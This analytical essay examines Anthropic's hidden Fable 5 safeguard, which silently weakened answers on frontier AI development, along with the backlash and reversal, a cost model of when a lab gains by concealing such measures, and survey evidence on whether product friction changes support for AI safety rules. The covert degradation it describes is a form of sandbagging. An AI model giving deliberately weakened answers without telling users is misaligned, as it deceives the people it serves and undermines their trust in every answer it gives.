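No lab has admitted to the fourth reason, but Anthropic's launch messages fit it. The company stressed how few sessions involved a fallback and said that in all the others Fable 5 performed as well as the restricted Mythos 5. Its head of product management, Dianne Na Penn, told Goldman that the company was "raising the bar on the intelligence of the models" while advancing safely. Each block that users see undercuts that message a little. Anthropic had also filed confidentially for a stock market listing shortly before the launch, which gave it a motive to avoid bad impressions but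 doesn't show that it acted on that motive.

OpenAI's newer principles leave less room for concealment. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, organizes the Model Spec around five values, including harm minimization, honesty and transparency, and human agency. The honesty value requires the model to tell the truth about its knowledge, actions and doubts, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) quotes a warning that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants is "risking paternalism or worse".

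A model that followed these rules could hardly weaken an answer without saying so. But the Spec describes how the model should behave, and a company can weaken answers by technical means the model doesn't choose. A rule about the model's honesty might not stop the company from doing that.

### The passage in Fable 5's system card

In Fable 5's 319-page system card, Anthropic said it would limit the model's effectiveness on requests aimed at frontier AI development, such as building the systems used to train large models or designing AI chips. It wrote that this safeguard would "not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer under its own name, but less effectively. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz quotes the card's assurance that Claude "will still respond helpfully", though a user who received a weakened answer might not have found it helpful.

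Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations (quoted in Willison (2026), *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*). The effect on those organizations could have been serious. If they sent an average amount of traffic and all the affected requests were theirs, the safeguard would have weakened responses to at least 30% of their requests (0.03 / 0.1). AI companies probably use Claude much more than average, so the real share would have been lower.

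The card's argument was about safety. Anthropic feared that Fable 5 would speed up other developers building equally risky systems without comparable safeguards, though it admitted it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, but a technical barrier would also stop people who ignored the terms.

### What the critics objected to

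Some critics objected mainly to the secrecy. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called it "shockingly hostile" to degrade research help without telling the user, according to Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*. Nathan Lambert, who builds open AI models, wrote in Interconnects that a model which becomes less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned AI". He found the visible filters for biology and cybersecurity frustrating but consistent, and asked why Anthropic hadn't built a similar filter for AI research.

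Others objected to the restriction itself, so making the safeguard visible would not answer them. Will Brown of Prime Intellect, an open-source AI startup, said it felt as if Anthropic was telling the public "We don't trust anybody else to do AI research" (The Decoder). Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic had the restriction backwards. If it wanted to slow progress at the frontier, he wrote, the leading lab should stop using its best model for AI research and let everyone else use it.

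According to Goldman, Ball also wrote that the policy greatly strengthened the argument that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Yitz had predicted something similar in 2022, that anger at restrictions would spread to work on catastrophic risk. Ball was describing how the policy would look, not endorsing the argument, but he knew Washington well and may have judged the mood correctly.

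Some people who disliked the secrecy still accepted the restriction. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep others from building frontier models with Fable 5, even if some were competitive, but he considered hiding the safeguard a serious mistake.

The research firm SemiAnalysis said that Fable 5 was degrading the firm's work on running AI models efficiently, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs target China* (2026). The firm may have been right, but a deliberately weakened answer looks much like an ordinary bad one. Anthropic made the cause of a bad answer even harder to identify, because people who know that a hidden safeguard exists can blame it for any disappointing result.

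### The apology and its price

Anthropic announced on June 10, the day after the launch, that it was changing course. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson said, and the company apologized. It kept the restriction, but flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Claude Opus 4.8, as they already did in biology and cybersecurity, and developers using the API would receive a reason for each block. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category.

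*After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the spokesperson also gave a new reason for the restriction. The safeguards would keep adversaries from using Claude to erode the edge that the United States and its allies had in advanced chips and the software that runs them. National security may well have been part of the plan from the start, but readers who had already seen the safety argument now had a second official explanation to compare with their own theory about competition.

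Anthropic warned that making the safeguard visible might mean more false positives while it refined the new classifier. Its revised system card says the company put the robustness and coverage of its classifiers first so that it could launch sooner, and would improve their precision later. One reader of Lambert's newsletter soon complained that Fable 5 had flagged a question about an obscure 2012 machine learning paper. A single comment doesn't show how common such mistakes were, but a wider safety margin would produce mistakes of this kind.

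### How a document reached people who never read it

This backlash began because Anthropic had described the safeguard, not because users had run into friction. The safeguard had been live for only a few hours, affected very few requests and was invisible to users.

A reader on Hacker News quoted the passage within an hour of someone posting the Anthropic system card there. Bloggers picked it up, then news sites, and the language grew stronger as it spread. Anthropic had written about limiting effectiveness. Willison described a model that "silently corrupts its replies", and the blogger mkotlikov wrote in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful* that it would "silently sabotage its own performance".

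Some of the facts changed too. Engadget reported that researchers had noticed the restriction themselves and that Anthropic's documentation didn't disclose it, but critics had found it in that documentation. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that the model would default to a less capable one, although the card had said the opposite. Someone who read only Engadget would have concluded that researchers had caught Anthropic hiding something it had published.

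Documents can therefore shape beliefs about a lab's strategy even if almost nobody opens them. This weakens the first two premises of the friction hypothesis, because many people formed a view of Anthropic's approach without encountering the safeguard. It also gives labs an unwelcome reason to keep quiet, since Anthropic was criticized for a measure it had disclosed, and a lab that hadn't disclosed it might have escaped criticism for months.

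### When does concealment pay?

A simple model shows what a lab would weigh if it cared only about its own interests. Let *d* be the chance that users discover a hidden measure and *L* the loss of trust if they do. Let *F* be the cost of the friction that hiding avoids, and *E* the value of the evasion it prevents. Concealment pays as long as

*d* × *L* < *F* + *E*

Suppose a visible filter would cost a lab $2 million a year in lost customers (*F*), and hiding it would prevent another $3 million a year in losses from evasion (*E*). Hiding the filter would then save the lab $5 million a year. If exposure would cost $50 million (*L*), concealment pays while the yearly chance of discovery is below 5 / 50, or 10%. At 5%, the expected loss is $2.5 million a year, half of what the lab saves. At 30%, it is $15 million, three times the savings.

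The chance of discovery depends mostly on who is affected. A lay user who asks once gets a poor answer and moves on, but a developer may run the same task many times. Suppose a hidden safeguard cuts the success rate on a programming task from 80% to 60%. A developer who ran that task about 80 times, and a comparable task outside the restricted subject another 80 times, would have roughly a four-in-five chance of finding a statistically significant difference, though she would still have to rule out bugs and other causes.

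Say that each affected developer has a 1% chance per year of proving the safeguard's existence in public. Eleven of them are enough to pass the 10% threshold:

1 − 0.99¹¹ = 0.105

If a lay user's chance is one in a million, it takes about 105,000 users to reach the same point. Both rates are invented, but the gap between the two groups is surely large. Anthropic had aimed its hidden safeguard at AI developers, the customers best equipped to find it. A lab that quietly weakened medical or emotional advice would run a much smaller risk of discovery, though not a negligible one, since ChatGPT's users noticed the router within weeks.

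By publishing the system card, Anthropic raised *d* to nearly 1 for the existence of the safeguard. It hid only which answers had been weakened, much as a shop might put up a sign saying that it employs plain-clothes detectives. That kept most of the protection against evasion. But with *d* near 1, the plan made sense only if Anthropic expected to lose little trust. Its apology for making the wrong tradeoff suggests that it did.

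### Lambert's trust

After the reversal, Lambert wrote in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* that the silent manipulation had damaged his trust in Anthropic more than restricted access would have. He had expected labs to restrict AI research eventually. Now that the block was visible, he could test whether it affected his work and plan around it.

Lambert's remark fits the model but doesn't settle whether concealment benefits a lab. Suppose a visible restriction would have lowered his trust in Anthropic by 10 points, and discovering the secret one lowered it by 30. Leaving evasion aside, hiding the restriction would still have been the better choice if he had less than a one-in-three chance of finding out. His chance was far higher because he follows system cards closely.

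He also points to a harm that the model leaves out. Once users know that a hidden safeguard exists, they have reason to doubt every answer, including those in the 99.97% of traffic it never touches, whereas a visible block affects only the person it stops. Lambert wrote that he couldn't trust the best model in the world in his own field, and his distrust didn't depend on having received a weakened answer. The loss of trust grows with the number of people who think they might be affected, which can be far larger than the number who are.

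He praised Anthropic's quick reversal but said it did not fully address "the trust that has been broken". He is one researcher, with a professional stake in open models, and he himself complained that a company could treat users this way and still lead the market. So *L* may have been small when measured in lost revenue. Anthropic reversed course anyway, perhaps because it cares what researchers think or hopes to hire them.

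In its apology, Anthropic told customers that "you should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place". If users discovered another hidden safeguard, the company would have to explain the broken promise as well as the safeguard.

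## Whether annoyance with products changes support for AI safety rules

Nathan Lambert complained about Fable 5 that he could no longer trust Anthropic. Someone in his position might oppose laws on AI safety, decide that companies like Anthropic need stricter ones, or not think about laws at all. The third premise, that experiences like his change people's politics as well as their opinion of a company, needs its own evidence.

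### Policy feedback and the submerged state

Policy feedback is the effect of people's experience of a rule or programme on their later political support for it. Social Security is the usual positive example, because it gave older Americans an income and a reason to vote against anyone who threatened it. *Lessons of Welfare* (Soss 1999) describes a negative example, in which welfare recipients whose caseworkers treated them arbitrarily came to expect the same from the government in general. A user who formed a view of AI regulation from a few refusals would be generalizing in much the same way.

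Feedback depends on people noticing the programme. Suzanne Mettler, a political scientist at Cornell University, uses the term "submerged state" for benefits that the American government delivers through tax breaks and private companies, so that recipients don't credit the government. *The Submerged State* (Mettler, 2011) draws on a 2008 survey of about 1,400 Americans, 57% of whom said they had never used a government social programme. When interviewers listed 21 programmes, 94% of those people said they had used at least one. Few recipients defend benefits like these, though businesses that profit from them may defend them fiercely.

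Applied to AI, the two ideas lead to opposite predictions. Suppose a lab has a biology filter that blocks a lot of harmless work, and replaces it with monitoring that nobody notices. If annoyance turns users against safety rules, support for the rules should rise. If people defend only what they can see, support should fall, or at least become too weak to withstand determined lobbying.

Both predictions depend on more steps for AI than for welfare. For annoyance to reduce support for the rules, a user has to attribute the block to safety rather than to a bug or a copyright filter, connect a company's own measure with public regulation, and care enough to change her mind. For visibility to increase support, she has to give the safeguard some credit when she sees it. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, people didn't think a system's answers were any more accurate when it sometimes refused.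 A conspicuous filter also shows users the inconvenience of safety but not its benefit, because nobody can look up the attacks it prevented the way a homeowner can look up what a tax deduction saved her.

Sometimes a law causes the friction. Tang and colleagues cite California's SB 243, which requires chatbot operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis hotlines. Some of the people they interviewed had found such generic handoffs dismissive or even unsafe. A Californian who dislikes such a message may be reacting to a state law, but she would probably blame the chatbot. Politicians can also connect annoyance with a product to AI policy for people, as President Trump did when he turned complaints about Gemini into an executive order on "woke AI".

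### The nearest experiments

No published experiment seems to have varied the friction in an AI product and then measured support for AI safety rules, so the evidence is indirect. Nahar and colleagues varied how often a system refused, but afterwards they asked only about the system and its refusals.

Adding a question about regulation to the survey wouldn't have been enough to show whether refusals change support for it, because each of the five groups had only about 120 people. If 66% of one group wanted more regulation, the survey could reliably have detected only a difference of about 17 percentage points or more between that group and another. A single session of refusals is unlikely to change support that much. To have the customary 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference, the survey would have needed about 1,400 people in each group.

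The closest substitute is a field experiment about working for an algorithm, Margalit and Raviv's *The Politics of Using AI in Policy Implementation*, which King's College London summarized for the public. In early 2023, 1,502 Americans on an online market for small jobs completed all its stages. They began by saying whether they would let algorithms replace people in decisions about matters such as parole, police patrols and food stamps. Most then hoped for a task that paid $3. The researchers randomly offered them either that task or one that paid $1, and told them that either an algorithm or a member of staff had made the choice. (The work was the same in both cases.)

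Workers assigned by the algorithm were less satisfied and put in less effort than those assigned by a person, and one worker it rejected suggested that it might have a bug. But several days later, in what looked like an unrelated survey, neither group had changed its views on algorithms in government, and a bad experience with the algorithm made no difference either. Reading eight expert comments about AI did change people's policy views slightly, and the change lasted for days.

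Losing $2 to an algorithm isn't much like a month of refusals from an AI product, and the survey covered the use of AI in government, not restrictions on AI companies. Only 15% of the workers were familiar with ChatGPT. Still, the workers didn't turn an irritating encounter with AI into a political opinion, and this is the best available test of whether people do.

A useful encounter with AI can have more effect. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (*Rage Against the Machine?*, 2024) recruited 1,041 working-age adults in the United Kingdom who already had ChatGPT accounts. In July 2023, they gave everyone three writing and reading tasks and encouraged about half, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT. Afterwards, the encouraged group was 7 to 10 percentage points less likely than the others to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some uses of it. They were also 5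 to 8 points more likely to expect benefits from AI.

Haslberger and colleagues randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT, so the difference can't be due to AI enthusiasts choosing to use it. But the experiment didn't vary how much friction users encountered. Most found ChatGPT helpful, so the experiment shows the effect of half an hour with a helpful chatbot, and nobody knows whether that effect lasted until the next day. If it did, products that work well may pose the bigger political risk to safety rules, because people who find a chatbot pleasant and useful may see less need for limits on it.

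### Use, trust and perceived risk

Use was also linked to more favorable views of AI in a survey of the wider public. In *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) surveyed 1,330 US adults in May 2024. Experience with a tool such as ChatGPT was associated with 0.26 points less concern about AI on a seven-point scale, and with 0.86 points more support for developing it further. The difference in concern was about as large as the one between women and men, with women 0.27 points more concerned. Palm and colleagues didn't ask about regulation, and people who support developing AI further may also want more rules for it.

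*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,099 US adults from the summer of 2023. Respondents rated their support for slowing AI development and for banning some advanced systems, including AI smarter than humans. Average support was 4.79 out of 7 for a slowdown and 4.71 for bans. The standard deviation, which measures how widely answers vary, was about 1.6 points for both. The coefficients below show how support changes, in standard deviations, when trust or perceived risk goes up by one standard deviation.

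| Predictor | Slowdown, trust only | Slowdown, with perceived risk | Bans, trust only | Bans, with perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | +0.23 | +0.16 | +0.20 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | +0.05 (could be chance) |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | not included | +0.49 | not included | +0.59 |

Perceived risk is the strongest predictor of support for AI safety rules. Much of the apparent effect of trust disappears after controlling for perceived risk, presumably because people who trust AI see less danger in it.

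Bullock and colleagues measured trust in companies partly by asking whether the makers of large language models put safety over profits, which is close to asking about a lab's alignment strategy. People who doubted that these companies do so were more likely to want a slowdown. So if refusals make users distrust a lab, they might increase demand for regulation rather than turn people against it.

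Refusals could also lower support for a slowdown, by making AI seem harmless or the fears about it silly. Suppose the coefficients are causal, and a year of friction lowers someone's trust in AI companies by 0.2 standard deviations and her perception of risk by 0.1. The loss of trust raises her support for a slowdown by 0.14 × 0.2 = 0.028 standard deviations, and the lower perceived risk reduces it by 0.49 × 0.1 = 0.049. The net effect is a drop of about three hundredths of a point on the seven-point scale. The 0.2 and 0.1 are invented, but the example shows that friction could affect opinion in two opposing ways and barely change poll results.

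Exposure to AI, which combined using it with seeing stories about it, was more weakly linked to policy support. It was associated with slightly lower support for a slowdown (−0.16) in a model that left out trust and risk, and had no significant link with support for bans. The main results list +0.16 for exposure in the full model, but this looks like a copying error because the figure and its test statistic are identical to those for trust in government. A second version of the model gives −0.03, which is effectively zero.

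In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a December 2025 survey that asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of hypothetical regulations. People chose proposals aimed at protecting people's safety about 56% of the time and proposals aimed at promoting innovation about 44%. Those who saw AI as risky or unpredictable, or expected it to affect them personally, favoured safety more strongly. The preference for safety was statistically significant in every country, including the United States, except China, where it was too weak.

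Unlike Bullock and colleagues, Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulation. They asked whether AI requires regulation at all, which people may well accept whatever they think of the companies. Distrust may matter more for support for a slowdown or a ban, which are more drastic. The hypothetical rules in their study were about AI in workplaces, policing and war, so respondents were probably not thinking about a chatbot's refusals.

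The third large study takes a different approach. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analyzed telephone interviews with 1,506 people in Germany from June 2023, using a Bayesian network. This is a diagram in which arrows run from some answers to others, and the probability of each answer depends only on the answers that point to it, called its parents:

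P(all answers) = P(answer 1 | its parents) × P(answer 2 | its parents) × …

A computer finds the arrows that fit the data best, within limits the researchers set. In this network, arrows led directly to support for legal requirements on AI from three things: what people thought of the EU's planned AI rules (which accounted for 33% of the variation in support), which parties they favoured (13%), and whether they had recently come across AI in the media (12%). Interest in AI accounted for 0.5%.

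Overall, 90% of respondents wanted legal requirements, including 92% of those who had recently seen or heard about AI in the media and 82% of the others. Opinions of the EU rules were overwhelmingly linked to fear that AI would become uncontrollable, which is again a form of perceived risk. This link doesn't prove causation, though, and only 23% of respondents had heard of the EU rules before they were asked to judge them. The survey also didn't ask about using AI, so Cremaschi and colleagues can't say whether use, let alone friction, affects support for rules.

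### Why use is a poor stand-in for friction

Heavy chatbot use is a poor measure of friction. The people who use chatbots most will meet the most refusals, but they also get the most benefit and probably liked AI more to begin with.

Suppose that 70% of light users want stricter rules. Heavy users like AI more, so only 50% of them would want stricter rules if they never met a refusal. But refusals annoy them and make them distrust the labs, so 55% do. A survey would then find support 15 points lower among the people who meet the most refusals, even though refusals had raised it. To isolate the effect of friction, a researcher would have to compare people who use AI equally often and for equally useful work but meet different numbers of refusals. Polling biology and law students before and after Anthropic relaxed its biology filter would have done this.

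National trends also show that use alone explains little about attitudes toward AI, since concern has grown as use has spread. By February 2026, 49% of US adults used chatbots, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). Pew Research Center found in June 2026 that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. The 2026 Bentley-Gallup survey found that attitudes toward AI had become less favorable after two years of improvement, most of all among young adults.

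Heavy users haven't turned against regulation either. In October 2026, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* found that 66% wanted more regulation, up six points since December, and 12% wanted less. The pollsters, who work for progressive groups, report that even AI's heaviest users and biggest fans want more regulation. For the reasons above, the poll doesn't isolate the effect of friction. But if refusals and fallbacks were turning large numbers of people against safety rules, opposition should have appeared first among heavy users.

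### The seat-belt interlock

Annoyance has ended a safety measure before. From the 1974 model year, US rules required new cars to have either automatic protection, such as airbags, or an ignition interlock, which kept the engine from starting until those in front had fastened their seat belts. Nearly all manufacturers chose the interlock. Its sensors could register a dog or a bag of groceries as an unbelted passenger, much as an AI safety classifier can flag a nursing lecture as a poisoning, and many owners had the device disconnected.

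The starter interlock got more people to wear seat belts. *Safety Belt Use in Automobiles with Starter-Interlock and Buzzer-Light Reminder Systems* (Robertson, 1975) reported that 59% of drivers wore them in 1974 cars, which had the interlock, compared with 28% in 1973 cars, which had only a buzzer and a light. In October 1974, Congress banned regulators from requiring the interlock anyway.

Another part of the same law is more useful for judging whether irritation spreads. It gave Congress a veto over any future rule requiring airbags or other automatic restraints, although airbags hadn't stopped anyone's car from starting. Two years later, the transport secretary suspended plans for such a rule because he expected widespread public resistance, according to the Supreme Court's 1983 *State Farm* decision. This suggests that irritation with one device made it harder to require a better one.

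But the law that removed the interlock rule also tightened safety rules that didn't annoy drivers. It made manufacturers repair safety defects free of charge and ordered new safety standards for school buses. Support for wearing belts later recovered. In 1984 New York became the first state to require adults to wear them, and nearly every other state followed. So the backlash led Congress to drop the interlock rule and set airbags back somewhat, but it didn't end support for car safety rules in general.

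The interlock is a poor comparison for AI safeguards that protect other people. A driver who disconnected it was mostly risking his own life, and could tell his congressman that this was nobody else's business. Someone who gets around a filter on dangerous biology puts strangers at risk, so users have a weaker claim to be left alone, but also less personal reason to care if the filter is removed. The interlock is more like ChatGPT's measures for people in crisis, where the user who loses the safeguard may be the one harmed.

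Every owner of a 1974 car dealt with the seat belt interlock on every trip and knew that the government had required it, whereas most chatbot users run into refusals only occasionally and know that they come from a company. AI safety rules would need to become far more intrusive to provoke the same kind of anger in Congress.

### Europe's cookie banners

Websites use cookie banners to ask visitors for permission to track them. EU law has required consent for most tracking since a 2009 amendment, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) raised the standard for valid consent in 2018. Neither law required websites to cover the page with a confusing box. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens and colleagues, 2020) examined the consent designs of 680 popular British websites and found that fewer than 12% met even minimal legal requirements. In an experiment, the researchers found that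 removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised consent by more than 20 percentage points.

Websites gain from making cookies tiresome to refuse, and the EU gets much of the blame. An AI lab could do the same with a safety law by complying in the clumsiest way available, telling users that regulators had left it no choice, and waiting for them to complain to their representatives. No lab has been shown to do this, but the psychology of cookie banners gives no reason to think it would fail.

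In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a fix for cookie banners in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Websites would have to let visitors refuse cookies with one click and couldn't ask again for six months. People could also set their preferences once in their browser, and some low-risk cookies would no longer need consent. The same package proposed to postpone parts of the EU's AI Act. The Commission justified the delay mainly by citing costs and readiness, but promising to remove an everyday nuisance makes it much easier to win support for a package of deregulation.

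Lawmakers can weaken the annoying part of a set of rules while strengthening a part that users don't see, as they did in 1974. Britain did this with its Data (Use and Access) Act of June 2025, which dropped the consent requirement for some low-risk cookies and raised the maximum fine for breaking the cookie rules from £500,000 to £17.5 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover.

Removing a cookie rule harms the same people who were clicking the banners, usually through a small loss of privacy that they never notice. Removing a biology filter takes nothing from most users but may expose a great many other people to an unlikely but terrible danger. Users also get to make the decision when they see a banner, but not when a model refuses their request. Better browser defaults may be all that someone tired of banners wants, but someone tired of refusals may want the lab to stop judging her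 requests, which a browser setting can't change.

### Jobs, utility bills and headlines

Issues much more prominent than product friction also shape public opinion about AI. In the US midterm elections of November 2026, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, utility bills that voters blamed on data centers, and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. Refusals and fallbacks were not a campaign theme. Of the three issues, only children's use concerns what chatbots say to users, and worried parents wanted more restrictions on chatbots.

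AI probably didn't decide many election races. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, 2026) describes its influence as limited to some local contests and ballot measures. But the campaigns reflected what people told pollsters. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that eight in ten Americans wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. Millman (2026), in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, found distrust of large technology companies in both parties. People can hold all these views without having used ChatGPT.

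Opinions of individual labs also moved with the news. Within days of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026 over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. Downloads don't measure trust, and some people were surely just curious about a company they hadn't heard of. But Claude was as likely to refuse a request that week as before, so friction can't explain the rise in downloads.

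The dispute was also better evidence about Anthropic than a refusal would have been. Take some invented numbers again, starting from an even chance that a lab is serious about limiting harm. If 30% of serious labs would give up a military contract over such limits and only 5% of careless ones would, seeing a lab do it should raise the estimate to

(0.5 × 0.30) / (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.86

or 86%, compared with 67% after the single refusal in the earlier example. A company can refuse a request for nothing, while losing the Pentagon as a customer is expensive. Even so, the dispute was about surveillance and weapons, and it shows little about how well Anthropic tests its models.

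Nine months later, by contrast, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a statement on November 18 calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". In it, the center accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. None of these charges concerns biology filters or song lyrics. The center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, from safety researchers as well as people who want AI to develop faster.

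A person who followed the headlines in 2026 could therefore have admired Anthropic in March and distrusted it in November without any change in her experience of using Claude. No published poll seems to have tracked trust in the company across both events, so the size of these swings is unknown. Many people can't have changed their minds this way, since about half of Americans hadn't heard of Anthropic that summer. Friction is most likely to shape beliefs among that half, because a refusal from Claude at work might be the only thing they ever learn about the company.

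### Fewer refusals, stricter rules

People can want a chatbot to stop refusing their own requests and still want the government to be tougher on the company behind it. If 66% of Americans want more regulation and more than 34% want fewer refusals for themselves, some people must want both. The share who want fewer refusals is very likely above 34%, given how much people disliked flat refusals in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues.

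Wanting less friction from AI products doesn't conflict with wanting safety rules if the rules cover things users never encounter. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89% of US adults supported making AI companies disclose their safety-test results, and 89% wanted independent review of the most powerful systems before release. Neither rule would make a chatbot refuse anything. The poll also found that 80% would let the federal government block a system it found risky, which could take away a model users like, as the suspension of Fable 5 did. Support was that high even though the poll took place in the weeks around that suspension.

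People can also consistently want fewer refusals for themselves and support a rule that restricts answers, because they distinguish themselves from everyone else. A novelist who asks about poisons knows that her question is for a murder mystery, but she doesn't know why a stranger is asking. Media researchers describe a similar pattern called the third-person effect, in which people think that harmful material influences others more than themselves and support restricting it for that reason.

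People who dislike a particular restriction may still support regulation. In a German survey, 73% of those who thought the EU's planned rules were too strict still wanted legal requirements for AI. The #keep4o movement demanded both fewer safety interventions in the model and more governance of the company that ran it.

Most polls don't ask people to weigh the drawbacks of AI safety rules. One exception is a 2025 Gallup survey cited in *AI Polling Memo 4.2026* (2026) by Public Citizen, an advocacy group that favours regulation. In that survey, 80% of respondents, including 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans, wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. But slower development is a drawback for the industry and for the future, and few people would notice it in daily life.

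Support may also depend on who enforces the rules. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in early 2026 that 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. According to The Next Web, Pew found in the same weeks that 67% did not trust the government to regulate AI and 59% did not trust companies to develop it responsibly. Navigator Research found the most trust in independent experts outside government and industry. People who already distrust the regulator may be less willing to accept a rule that inconveniences them.

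Pollsters could learn more by asking people whether they would accept one more needless refusal a week, or show an ID before discussing virology, if that made a serious attack less likely. Zheng and colleagues came close when they asked participants which kinds of content chatbots should refuse, from privacy violations to dangerous topics. But that question was about other people's bad requests, and participants had no stake in the answer. Until pollsters ask about the inconvenience, high support for safety rules mostly reflects what people want companies to do and gives little evidence of how much inconvenience they would accept.
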